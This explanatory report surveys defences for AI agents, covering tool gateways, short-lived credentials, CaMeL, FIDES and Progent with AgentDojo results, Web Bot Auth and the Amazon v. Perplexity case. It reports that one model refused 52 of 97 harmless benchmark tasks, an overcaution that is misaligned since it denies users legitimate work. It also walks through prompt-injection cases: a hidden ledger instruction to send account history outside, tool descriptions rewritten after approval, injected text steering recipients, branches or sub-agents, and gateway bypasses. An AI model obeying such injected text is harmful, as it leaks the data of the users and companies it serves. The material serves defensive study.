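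The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems because Yuan and colleagues took the attacks from published lists of known techniques, the same techniques the patterns are meant to match. They acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants, and they report no test in which an attacker knew the patterns and tried to avoid them. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of real ones, the result would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

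The false alarms could matter more in daily use. At a false alarm rate of 1.2%, Aegis would stop about one harmless call in 83, and an agent can make several hundred calls a day. Each false alarm either interrupts the work or adds another prompt that a person may approve without reading.

Patterns also do little to protect the shop, because a fraudulent refund of 95 dollars looks just like a legitimate one. The shop would need a policy on amounts. Aegis limits each agent to 100 requests a minute, but at 100 dollars each, that would still allow 10,000 dollars in refunds a minute.

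### Cloudflare's case for short-lived credentials

Silverlock argues that companies give agents credentials designed for long-running software. A payroll system, for example, runs for years, so it often gets a long-lived key with broad permissions. An agent may finish its task in minutes, but a key like that keeps working, and copies may remain in memory or in logs. Silverlock proposes a credential that covers one task and expires when the task ends. It works only with a second key held by the software around the model, so a thief who copies the credential alone can't use it.

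However, an expiry time doesn't stop an agent that goes wrong during its task. Silverlock notes that an agent can read a table and send it to an outside address before a control designed for human speed reacts. The check therefore has to come before each action, and permission for one action shouldn't carry over to the next. People should approve only the few actions that deserve their attention.

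Silverlock illustrates this with an agent that compares a company's accounts every night. Its credential lasts ten minutes and lets it fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post a short summary. Once the agent has fetched the report, which counts as protected data, the system withdraws the agent's access to the processor and the support desk. One of the ledgers contains a hidden instruction to send the full account history to the support desk. The agent tries to follow it, but the system blocks the request. The rule depends only on whether the agent has received protected data, so the system doesn't need to track where each piece of data goes afterwards.

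Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this argument. Its *Securing the AI Revolution* advertises a single gateway for all of a company's MCP servers, and its *Everything we launched during Agents Week* announces further controls on risky tool calls. Silverlock reports no measurements, and the accounting agent is only an illustration. But companies can follow the advice on credentials without buying from Cloudflare, and MCP's own security guidance also recommends short-lived tokens. The case for running every check through one company's network is less well supported.

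Silverlock also leaves open the problem of an agent that works for a whole team when some members are allowed to see data that others are not. The agent could reveal one person's data in an answer to a colleague who isn't allowed to see it. Silverlock knows of no widely used system that fully prevents this.

### Calls that take another path

An agent that can run commands and open network connections may be able to bypass the gateway by reaching a service without MCP. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis doesn't protect against calls made outside the software it modifies. A gateway alone therefore doesn't meet Anderson's condition that a monitor must check every request.

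The company can block the other paths at the network exit, as the sandboxes in GitLab and Claude Code do. CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, published a test set-up that does this with existing open-source programs.

A company can also look for calls that avoid the gateway. PPC Land's *Cloudflare Gateway blocks MCP calls that bypass approved portals* (2026) describes a Cloudflare feature, released in August 2026, that identifies MCP traffic and can block connections that skip the approved gateway. The feature works only on traffic that the company decrypts, and it recognises MCP by typical signs, so it will probably miss some calls. It also can't detect an agent that contacts a service without using MCP.

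Keeping the API key only in the gateway gives further protection. If the payment company requires that key, it will reject any direct call from the agent, whichever path the call took. This protection fails if another copy of the key exists, for example in an old settings file on the agent's machine.

A gateway on the network usually can't check calls to MCP servers on the user's own machine, because the application and the server exchange messages inside the machine. MCP's security guidance warns that these servers can have direct access to the user's system and recommends running them in a sandbox.

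### Tools that change after approval

An administrator approves a tool as it is described that day, but MCP lets the server change its list of tools later, which it needs to do whenever the developer adds a feature. A malicious server could offer a harmless tool, wait for approval and then rewrite the description. The model reads the description when it chooses a tool, so a prompt injection in the new text can reach it. Padilla cites earlier research that calls this a "rug pull" but didn't measure how often it happens.

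A gateway can defend against this by saving each tool's description and input definition when someone approves them. If either changes, the gateway blocks the tool until a person reviews the new version. Frequent updates could cause approval fatigue too. The comparison also can't detect a server that keeps the same description and input definition but changes what the tool does. The shop could avoid most of this risk by running the refund server itself.

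A server can attach notes about how a tool behaves, but MCP requires clients to distrust these notes unless they trust the server. A gateway therefore shouldn't exempt a tool from approval just because its server labels it harmless. Two servers may also each offer a tool called "search", so a policy should identify the server as well as the tool.

### Many credentials in one place

Taking credentials away from the agents means storing them in the gateway. An attacker who gained control of the gateway could use every service behind it and skip the approval step. Abeles makes a similar point about package proxies.

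Cloudflare's gateway, for example, can store the secret that identifies a company's application to services such as Slack and GitHub. Cloudflare encrypts the secret, and users still log in to each service with their own accounts. Using separate accounts is safer than sharing one, because the stored secret alone shouldn't give access to anyone's data.

A gateway that acts for many clients can also let one client use the approval a user gave to another. MCP's security guidance describes a gateway that uses one identity at an outside service for all its clients. After a user has approved one client, the service might skip the consent prompt when a different, possibly malicious, client makes a request. The guidance therefore requires the gateway to get the user's consent for each client separately.

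Silverlock acknowledges that the system coordinating these checks is a shared point of failure, and proposes that it refuse every call when it breaks. For the shop, that would mean no refunds until someone repaired the system. Many companies will be tempted to let calls through instead, much as GitLab by default runs a flow even if its sandbox can't start.

Even so, a gateway is usually better than leaving keys with each agent. An agent reads untrusted text and may run untrusted code, while a gateway can be a much simpler program that does neither. A gateway also gives the company one place to replace a stolen key. The company should still give each key as few permissions as possible. For example, if the shop has the payment company enforce a daily refund limit on the key, an attacker who takes over the gateway can't exceed that limit.

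## Permitting a tool call by where its data came from: CaMeL

A tool gateway can check that an agent may send email and that the recipient is on a permitted list. It usually can't determine whether the user chose that recipient or the agent copied the address from a stranger's message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that confidential data can therefore leak through permitted email. Data can similarly leak through a sandbox's permitted domains.

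A stricter list of recipients doesn't solve this, because the software compares only the name and has no record of why the agent is using it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives the example of a contact called Lily, whose name appears in both legitimate tasks and attacks. Removing her from the list would stop those attacks but also break the legitimate tasks.

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, records where each piece of data came from and checks that record before every tool call. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. CaMeL uses information-flow control, a technique much older than AI agents, which labels data, keeps the labels attached as a program combines and copies the data, and uses them to restrict where the data may go.

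### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, which was to split an agent between two language models. One model plans the work and never sees outside data, while the other reads outside data and has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains what DeepMind added. A request now goes through these steps:

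1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language. The program contains every tool call that the task might need.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It stores each tool's result with a label that records the sources of the data and who may read it.
3. When the program needs a fact from a document or an email, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model. This model returns a value in a fixed form, such as an email address.
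4. The new value inherits the labels of everything that went into it. An address taken from an untrusted email is therefore untrusted too.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short piece of code that looks at the tool, its inputs and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

The labels fix a flaw that DeepMind found in Willison's original idea. Injected text could make the quarantined model return the wrong address, even though it could not add a tool call to the plan. The agent would then follow the plan using the attacker's data.

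### Sending a file to an address in the meeting notes

In DeepMind's main example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document that he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. If other people can edit the notes and Bob already has access to the document, the values in the program could have these labels:

| Value | Where it came from | Label |
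|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | A file that other people can edit | Untrusted source |
| Name of the document | The quarantined model, reading the notes | Untrusted source |
| Recipient's address | The quarantined model, reading the notes | Untrusted source |
| Contents of the document | The user's online drive | Only the user and Bob may read it |

If a policy allows email only to trusted recipients, the interpreter checks the label on the address. An address from the notes is labeled untrusted, so the interpreter stops the call and can ask the user to approve the address, whether it is Bob's or an attacker's. If the user had typed the address into the request, it would count as trusted and the interpreter would send the email without asking.

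*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a different policy, which uses the document's label to forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. This policy would allow sending the document to Bob's real address and block sending it to a stranger's without asking the user, so it wouldn't add to approval fatigue. Someone who tampered with the notes could still change which document Bob receives, but only to another one he is allowed to read. The policy works only if the company keeps accurate records of who may read what.

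### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the CaMeL paper, define CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that the agent follows a plan shaped only by the user's request and other trusted information. Outside data can affect which of the plan's existing branches runs but can't add a new one. The second is that the interpreter enforces the policies on every tool call. Without policies, control-flow integrity still holds, but nothing protects the inputs to each call.

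The guarantee doesn't cover whether the planning model understood the request, whether the policies are right or whether the quarantined model's answers are true. CaMeL also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a company using it would still want its gateway to detect descriptions that change after approval.

CaMeL also has no mathematical proof that its labels catch everything. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies gaps in the tracking. For example, CaMeL updates labels only for the steps that a program runs, although skipping a step can also reveal a secret. The paper presents an alternative interpreter with machine-checked security proofs, which comes closer to Anderson's condition that people must be able to verify a monitor completely.

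### FIDES and Progent

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also uses labels but lets the agent plan as it goes. Its labels cover both trust and confidentiality. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If the model reads the variable, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as bank transfers. FIDES can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about the data, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A policy may let the main model see the answer, since an attacker can do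 little with a yes or a no.

FIDES controls the direct movement of data, but someone who can observe the agent's tool calls could still infer a secret from their order.

Progent's rules cover tools and their inputs, like the gateway policies for refunds, but a language model writes new rules for each task. The system doesn't track where data came from. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first rules permit only a search for that email. After the agent reads the list, the model proposes rules for the other tools the agent needs.

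Progent then uses a solver, a program that can prove logical statements, to check whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones did not. If not, Progent applies them automatically. Otherwise, it asks for approval, which happened for 6% of updates in tests. Developers can also put Progent between an existing agent and its tools, whereas CaMeL requires them to rebuild the agent.

### Results on AgentDojo

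AgentDojo, the usual test for these systems, simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and the workplace chat service Slack. It measures how many of 97 harmless tasks an agent completes, and how often instructions planted in the agent's data achieve an attacker's goal.

Two independent groups have run CaMeL on all 97 tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared adapted copies of CaMeL and Progent with its own system. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, without attacks, as a baseline for its extension of CaMeL. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, and Shi and colleagues tested Progent, both with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

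| System | Tested by | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Costa and colleagues | 84% | 152 |
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | 50% | 0 |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | 30% | 0 of 629 |
| CaMeL | Nikolaou and colleagues | 51% | Not tested |
| Progent | *SecureClaw* | 61% | At least 20 of 629 |
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | About the same as without Progent | 1.0%, down from 39.9% |

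The percentages for FIDES and for no defence are averages across the four environments. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the groups used different models and different versions of the code. Still, both systems that check labels stopped every attack in these tests but failed at about half or more of the harmless tasks.

Nikolaou and colleagues found that in 22 of the 97 tasks, CaMeL's plan didn't do what the user wanted, with or without their extension. In another 17, both versions blocked the plan on security grounds although there was no attack. Policies seem to account for much of the drop in completed tasks, since Garby and colleagues report that switching them on halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes.

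FIDES got a perfect score partly because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it would have to distrust more of its data, and its agent would probably complete fewer tasks. But an ordinary agent under the same kind of policy checks completed only 42% of tasks, so hiding data in variables does recover some of the tasks lost to the checks. FIDES's advantage over that agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points when Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

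Shi and colleagues tested Progent under harsh conditions by automatically approving every request for wider permissions. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%.

CaMeL also costs more to run. Developers usually pay for a model by the token, a unit of text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defence. This is partly because the plans are long. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the design to agents that operate a computer's screen, the planning model produced about three times as much output as the quarantined model.

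AgentDojo is becoming less informative as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted it for groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five undefended models. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because the benchmark resembles an attack. The researchers warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, since attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model tested. CaMeL's control-flow guarantee doesn't depend on how an attack is worded, so it remains useful even if a model resists every known attack.

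### When one agent instructs another

In 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents delegate to sub-agents, even if every agent runs CaMeL. One agent handles outside text as untrusted data but then includes it in its instructions to a sub-agent. The sub-agent treats those instructions as its user's request, so its planning model receives the text as trusted. In one test, a group of three agents sent job applicants' details to an outside address this way.

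Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail in any hierarchy of two or more agents if one of the agents' tools returns untrusted data, so the failure isn't just a rare programming mistake. The proof assumes only that a user can ask an agent to use a tool and pass on the result.

Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. The sub-agent instead receives that output in variables that its planning model can't read, and the output keeps its labels.

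On the adapted AgentDojo, running CaMeL in each agent cut the average rate of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL cut it to zero. Since 0.2% was already low, the proof is a better reason to adopt multi-CaMeL than the benchmark result.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how much CaMeL reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for groups of agents. Ordinary CaMeL reduced it by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 points and less than one point. These tests used no policies, so a company that turned policies on would probably see task completion fall further.

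### Who writes the policies

The CaMeL paper concedes that users have to specify and maintain security policies, and that approval fatigue remains a problem. Willison, who otherwise welcomes the design, is nervous about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, because he finds it hard himself.

Writing the rules takes considerable work, even for a simulated office and bank. Nikolaou and colleagues report that CaMeL's AgentDojo set-up has 28 policies for tools that change something, and that another 46 tools, which only read data, need rules for labelling their output. Experts could write most of these rules once for each tool, so users wouldn't have to. Costa and colleagues covered all of AgentDojo's tools with three general policies, but they still had to label the data.

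Progent hands the job to a language model, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that injected text in a tool's result could lead that model to loosen the rules. Progent's solver detects such a change, but someone still has to reject it. In the ASB test, some malicious tools looked so much like legitimate ones that Shi and colleagues doubt a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

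A policy check can also fail after the agent has done most of the work. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool and sends a faulty plan back for repair. It can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. In one test, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the seven plans to include problems that CaMeL can't express, so the test shows what the extension adds but not how often companies would need it.

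### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

Some requests don't contain enough information to plan the steps in advance. For example, a user who asks an agent to carry out Alice's to-do list wants it to follow instructions in an email, which is also what an attacker wants. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, including more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, as ones where the right steps depend on what the agent finds. FIDES blocked many of the banking tasks because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

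CaMeL's planning model can prepare for several possibilities, such as changes to a website's pages, by writing a branch for each. But Zingrillo, Foerster and Shumailov (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, show that outside data can push the agent into a harmful branch that the plan already contains. They wrote 101 tasks to test this on agents that operate graphical interfaces. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against ordinary agents and 89.5% against agents with separate planning and quarantined models, so the separation alone gave very little protection. Zingrillo and colleagues propose limiting each branch in advance, including where it may send data. As with policies, someone has to choose those limits well.

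### False text

An attacker may want only to mislead the user. Costa and colleagues note that instructions in an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. The agent would still make the right tool calls and break no policy. A stricter policy could require every input to be trusted, but it would also stop the agent from sending summaries of outside email. Progent excludes such attacks from its scope, along with those that persuade an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

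In the library update, CaMeL could prevent malicious release notes from making the agent send the company's code to a stranger. But if the notes falsely claimed the new version had passed a security review, the agent might repeat the claim in its pull request. CaMeL's labels would at least record that the claim came from the release notes, so the pull request could mark it as unverified.

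## Websites that ask agents to identify themselves: signed requests and Amazon v. Perplexity

The controls described so far are mostly used by the people who run an agent. A website's operator can't see the agent's sandbox, its tool gateway or the labels on its data, and has to work out from incoming requests whether a visitor is a person or a program, and whose program it is. A shop might welcome an agent that compares a few prices for a customer but slow down one that loads ten thousand pages an hour. A news site might admit a search engine but refuse a company that collects text to train models.

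### robots.txt, browser names and network addresses

The traditional tool is robots.txt, a text file where a site's owner lists which automated visitors may fetch which pages. It is aimed mainly at crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk. The file is only a request, because it has an effect only if a crawler looks for it, finds its own name there and follows the rules. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare report by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, calls robots.txt voluntary and recommends blocking unwanted visitors on the network, a service Cloudflare sells.

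A site has to recognise a visitor before it can block it. Every web request can carry a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or program that sent it. The sender writes this line, so anyone can claim to be Google's crawler or an ordinary browser. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that an honest agent may also want to give a browser's name so that pages display properly.

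Network addresses are harder to fake, and many operators publish the ones their programs use. But an agent often runs on machines rented from a cloud company, which publishes the addresses as its own, so a website can't easily tell which customer is using one. An operator can buy a block of addresses, but that is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from earlier use. Addresses help even less when an agent works through a browser on the user's own computer, because the agent's requests and the user's come from the same address.

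An operator could also agree on a password with each site. That works for a few partners, but an agent may visit any site on the internet.

### A signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an agent prove its identity with a cryptographic signature. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), an existing standard for signing parts of a web request. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, describe a process that would look like this for a company running a shopping agent:

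1. The company creates a private key and a matching public key. It publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. Before the agent requests a page, its software signs the name of the site that it is contacting and the address where the company publishes its keys. The signature also covers the time, an expiry time and a fingerprint that identifies the key.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers. They contain the signature, a list of what it covers and the address of the keys.
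4. The site fetches the public keys from that address, unless it already has a recent copy, and picks the one that matches the fingerprint.
5. The site uses that key to check the signature.
6. The site applies its own rule. It might record the visit, limit the number of requests, or refuse the agent altogether.

The site can check signatures itself or leave this to a proxy in front of it. The agent and the site need no prior relationship, which makes the system practical for small agents and small sites. The site may refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature.

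Fetching the keys also creates a risk, because a stranger chooses the address. Meunier and Major advise sites to limit the file's size and the time spent fetching it, and to refuse any such address that leads into their own private network.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. The site can then recognise the same agent on its next visit, even if its network address has changed.

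Meunier and Major say that the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and start again at another. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

The signature also doesn't identify the principal, the customer who sent the agent. The shop learns only which company's agent is visiting, unless the agent logs in to the customer's account. Meunier and Major warn against tying a key to one person, because sites could use it to track that person. Linking an agent to a responsible person therefore requires a separate identifier.

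The minimum signature covers only the site's name, so anyone who copies it can attach it to a different request to the same site. A signature made for reading a product page would also be valid for a request that submits a form, although the copier would still need the customer's login to buy anything. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An agent can limit reuse further by also signing the page's path, the request's type and a digest of its contents, but the draft doesn't require any of these.

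If a thief steals the private key, the company can remove the matching public key from its website. Sites that saved a copy of the public key will keep accepting requests signed with the stolen key until they refresh that copy, because the protocol includes no way to notify them of the removal.

Most web requests are unsigned, and a site can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a person, an old program or an agent hiding its identity. Signatures can therefore help a site admit agents it trusts, but not detect agents that imitate people.

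### The state of the standard

Meunier (2025) announced the first two drafts in May 2025 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF then set up a working group. According to *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog, the group's deadline for submitting its specifications was 30 April 2026. The group missed that deadline. In August, a working-group draft replaced Meunier and Major's draft. The current version, from September, may still change and expires on 5 March 2027 unless someone updates it.

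Some companies already use the protocol. Meunier and Major mention deployments that still send a header in an older format, and Cloudflare verifies signatures for sites on its network. A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a card with an agent's identity, its purpose and the number of requests to expect. An Amazon employee co-wrote the draft. The commitment of a few large companies could quickly make signing common, but it isn't evidence of how many agents sign today.

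### How much traffic comes from agents

Weiss and colleagues reported in July 2026 that "agent traffic crossed a historic threshold", because more than half of internet traffic was now non-human. That figure doesn't measure agent traffic, since non-human traffic includes search crawlers, training crawlers and many other automated programs unrelated to AI agents. The report takes its data from Radar, Cloudflare's public traffic service, and from a presentation to investors, and it doesn't define an agent.

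Cloudflare's own breakdown of crawlers shows that the word "agent" can cover traffic with different purposes. Among the crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, 52% of requests in June 2026 were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025. More than 36% came from crawlers that combine training with search and work for agents. Cloudflare can't tell how much of that mixed traffic was responding to a user's request.

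Whether bots make up a majority of traffic also depends on what is counted. PPC Land reports Cloudflare data showing that 57.5% of requests for web pages were automated in June 2026. Across all web requests, the bot share was 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which also uses Cloudflare's data. The shares probably differ because a person's browser fetches many images and scripts with each page, while a crawler may take only the text.

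The change was also probably less sudden than the report suggests. TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025* said that bots unrelated to AI made half of all page requests in 2025, already more than people did. AI bots averaged 4.2% of page requests that year.

The most quoted figure on agents that act on a person's behalf comes from the security company HUMAN, which found that their traffic grew by about 7,851% in a year. That is roughly an eightyfold increase, but it doesn't show what share of total traffic comes from these agents. If they had started at one request in 100,000, they would still make fewer than one in 1,000. The figure does suggest that agents that click links and fill in forms are spreading much faster than crawlers.

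Cloudflare has a commercial interest in these numbers, since it sells site owners tools to identify AI visitors, block them and negotiate payment. It sees only traffic on its own network, although that covers more than 20% of the web. Nobody can correct the figures for agents that pass as people, because Cloudflare counts their requests as human.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known dispute over such an agent involves Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional Assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, look for products and place orders. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next, according to the appeals court's description quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

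Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers.

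Perplexity argues in its defence that the Assistant acts for a customer who is entitled to use the account, and that customers may choose their own software. It also complained that Amazon wants to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California temporarily barred Perplexity from using the Assistant in Amazon customers' accounts. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), she found that a customer's permission was probably not enough when the website had refused. She relied on Power Ventures, an earlier appeals court ruling against a company that kept entering Facebook accounts with their owners' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. PPC Land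 reports that she delayed the injunction for seven days, and the appeals court later suspended it while considering the case.

**The appeal.** On 4 August, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, lifted the injunction. They concluded that Amazon would probably lose its claim under the CFAA because Perplexity had not itself "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* reports that the panel reasoned that the user's browser contacts Amazon and the Assistant is a tool the user operates. The judges also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

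This was the first federal appeal ruling on agents' access to websites, but it is narrower than Perplexity's defence. The panel decided who was accessing the site, based on how Comet is built. It didn't rule that a customer's permission overrides a site's refusal. A court might decide differently about an agent whose browser runs on its developer's servers. Retail Insight Network reports that the judges limited the ruling to the facts before them and left open whether an agent's developer could be liable on other legal grounds.

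Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers behave. If Amazon can show that those servers do contact its store, it could undermine the finding on which the August ruling rests.

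Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the complaint but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case continues, and the injunction from the March order is not in force.

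### Blocking an agent without a court

The August ruling limits Amazon's use of the anti-hacking law, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to serve agents. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Constantin quotes the message users saw: "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use".

Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. Amazon evidently recognised it anyway, presumably from its behaviour or its network addresses. Such detection can miss agents or mistake people for them, and it gives operators a reason to make their agents imitate people more closely. A signature would identify the agent reliably, but it would also make the agent very easy to block. Perplexity had the same reason to decline to use a recognisable user-agent string. Operators are more likely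 to sign requests if sites offer something in return, such as permission to make more of them.

### The case for letting sites refuse

Amazon argues that a shopping agent should respect a business's decision about whether to take part in its service, just as a food delivery app needs to respect a restaurant's. The comparison fits an agent that recommends shops and places orders under its own name. It fits Comet less well, because the customer already has an Amazon account and uses the Assistant to operate it.

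Security is a better reason. An agent logged in to an account can spend the customer's money, and a prompt injection could make it act against that customer. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said in its launch announcement that Muse can't see passwords or payment details because they are kept in secure storage and used from there. Amazon can't easily check this from outside, and it may have to deal with the customer if something goes wrong.

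Publishers have an economic reason to want agents to identify themselves. Many used to let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent readers back, but an AI system that answers the reader's question may send none. Weiss and colleagues report that human visits have fallen by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories. They also count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, and credit blocking with giving publishers bargaining power. Cloudflare sells blocking services and so benefits from its explanation for those deals, but a publisher that can't refuse access has little to sell. News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' association, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

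### The case against

The strongest objection is that customers should be free to choose their own tools. Browsers already fill in passwords, translate pages and block advertisements without each site's permission. If a shop can forbid an agent that compares prices, it can force customers back to pages designed to sell them more. Amazon told reporters that agents bypass the personalisation on its shopping pages, but some customers may prefer to avoid that personalisation.

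Using the anti-hacking law to enforce the refusal could make a breach of a shop's terms count as computer fraud. The EFF, a digital rights group, argued that the law requires unauthorised "access" and that the users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, joined its brief. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

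A seller as large as Amazon can make an agent far less useful by refusing it, whereas a customer turned away by a small shop can easily go elsewhere. Such a seller could also admit only agents whose developers agree to its terms, which would favour large companies and leave users with less choice. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) calls for systems that work together, so that no single agent or platform becomes a person's only gateway to the internet.

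Network companies gain power as well. Cloudflare serves 36% of the most-visited websites, and since July 2025 it has blocked AI training crawlers by default on every new domain. Most owners probably keep the default, so one company's decision can close a large part of the web to a crawler. Cloudflare could apply a similar default to shopping agents. Nearly 80% of leading AI companies are Cloudflare customers, and one of its engineers co-wrote the signature protocol.

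The protocol lets anyone with a website publish a key, and any site can check a signature without Cloudflare or any other central gatekeeper. But most sites won't want to judge thousands of unfamiliar agents themselves, and many will probably use a list that a network company maintains. A new agent with a valid signature could then still be blocked by most sites until it gets onto that list.

Requiring an agent to identify itself is easier to defend than refusing it outright. A site that can identify an agent can limit its requests, ask the customer to confirm a purchase, or block the agent if it abuses the site, while customers can still choose which software to use. This compromise would need some protection against a dominant site that requires identification and then refuses every competitor's agent. Web Bot Auth can't provide that protection, because it lets the site decide which agents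 to accept.

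## Agent identifiers that lead back to a responsible person

A signed web request can show a shop which company's agent is visiting, but not which customer sent it. If the agent cheats the shop or damages its systems, the shop may need to find that customer. An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's actions that links them to that agent and, through records, to its principal. Number plates work similarly. A witness writes down a car's number, and the police look up the owner.

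### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was the first full treatment of the idea. It proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs to show governments and the public where, why, how and by whom agents are used.

Designers of an identifier must decide which actions carry it, who can see it and how specific it is. It might be needed for a purchase but not for a weather request, and visible to the bank handling a payment but not to the recipient. It could point to a particular agent or show only that an agent was involved. It could also link to an "agent card" that describes the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. If several people reported a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier on the payments to a card and ask the company running the agent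 to shut it down.

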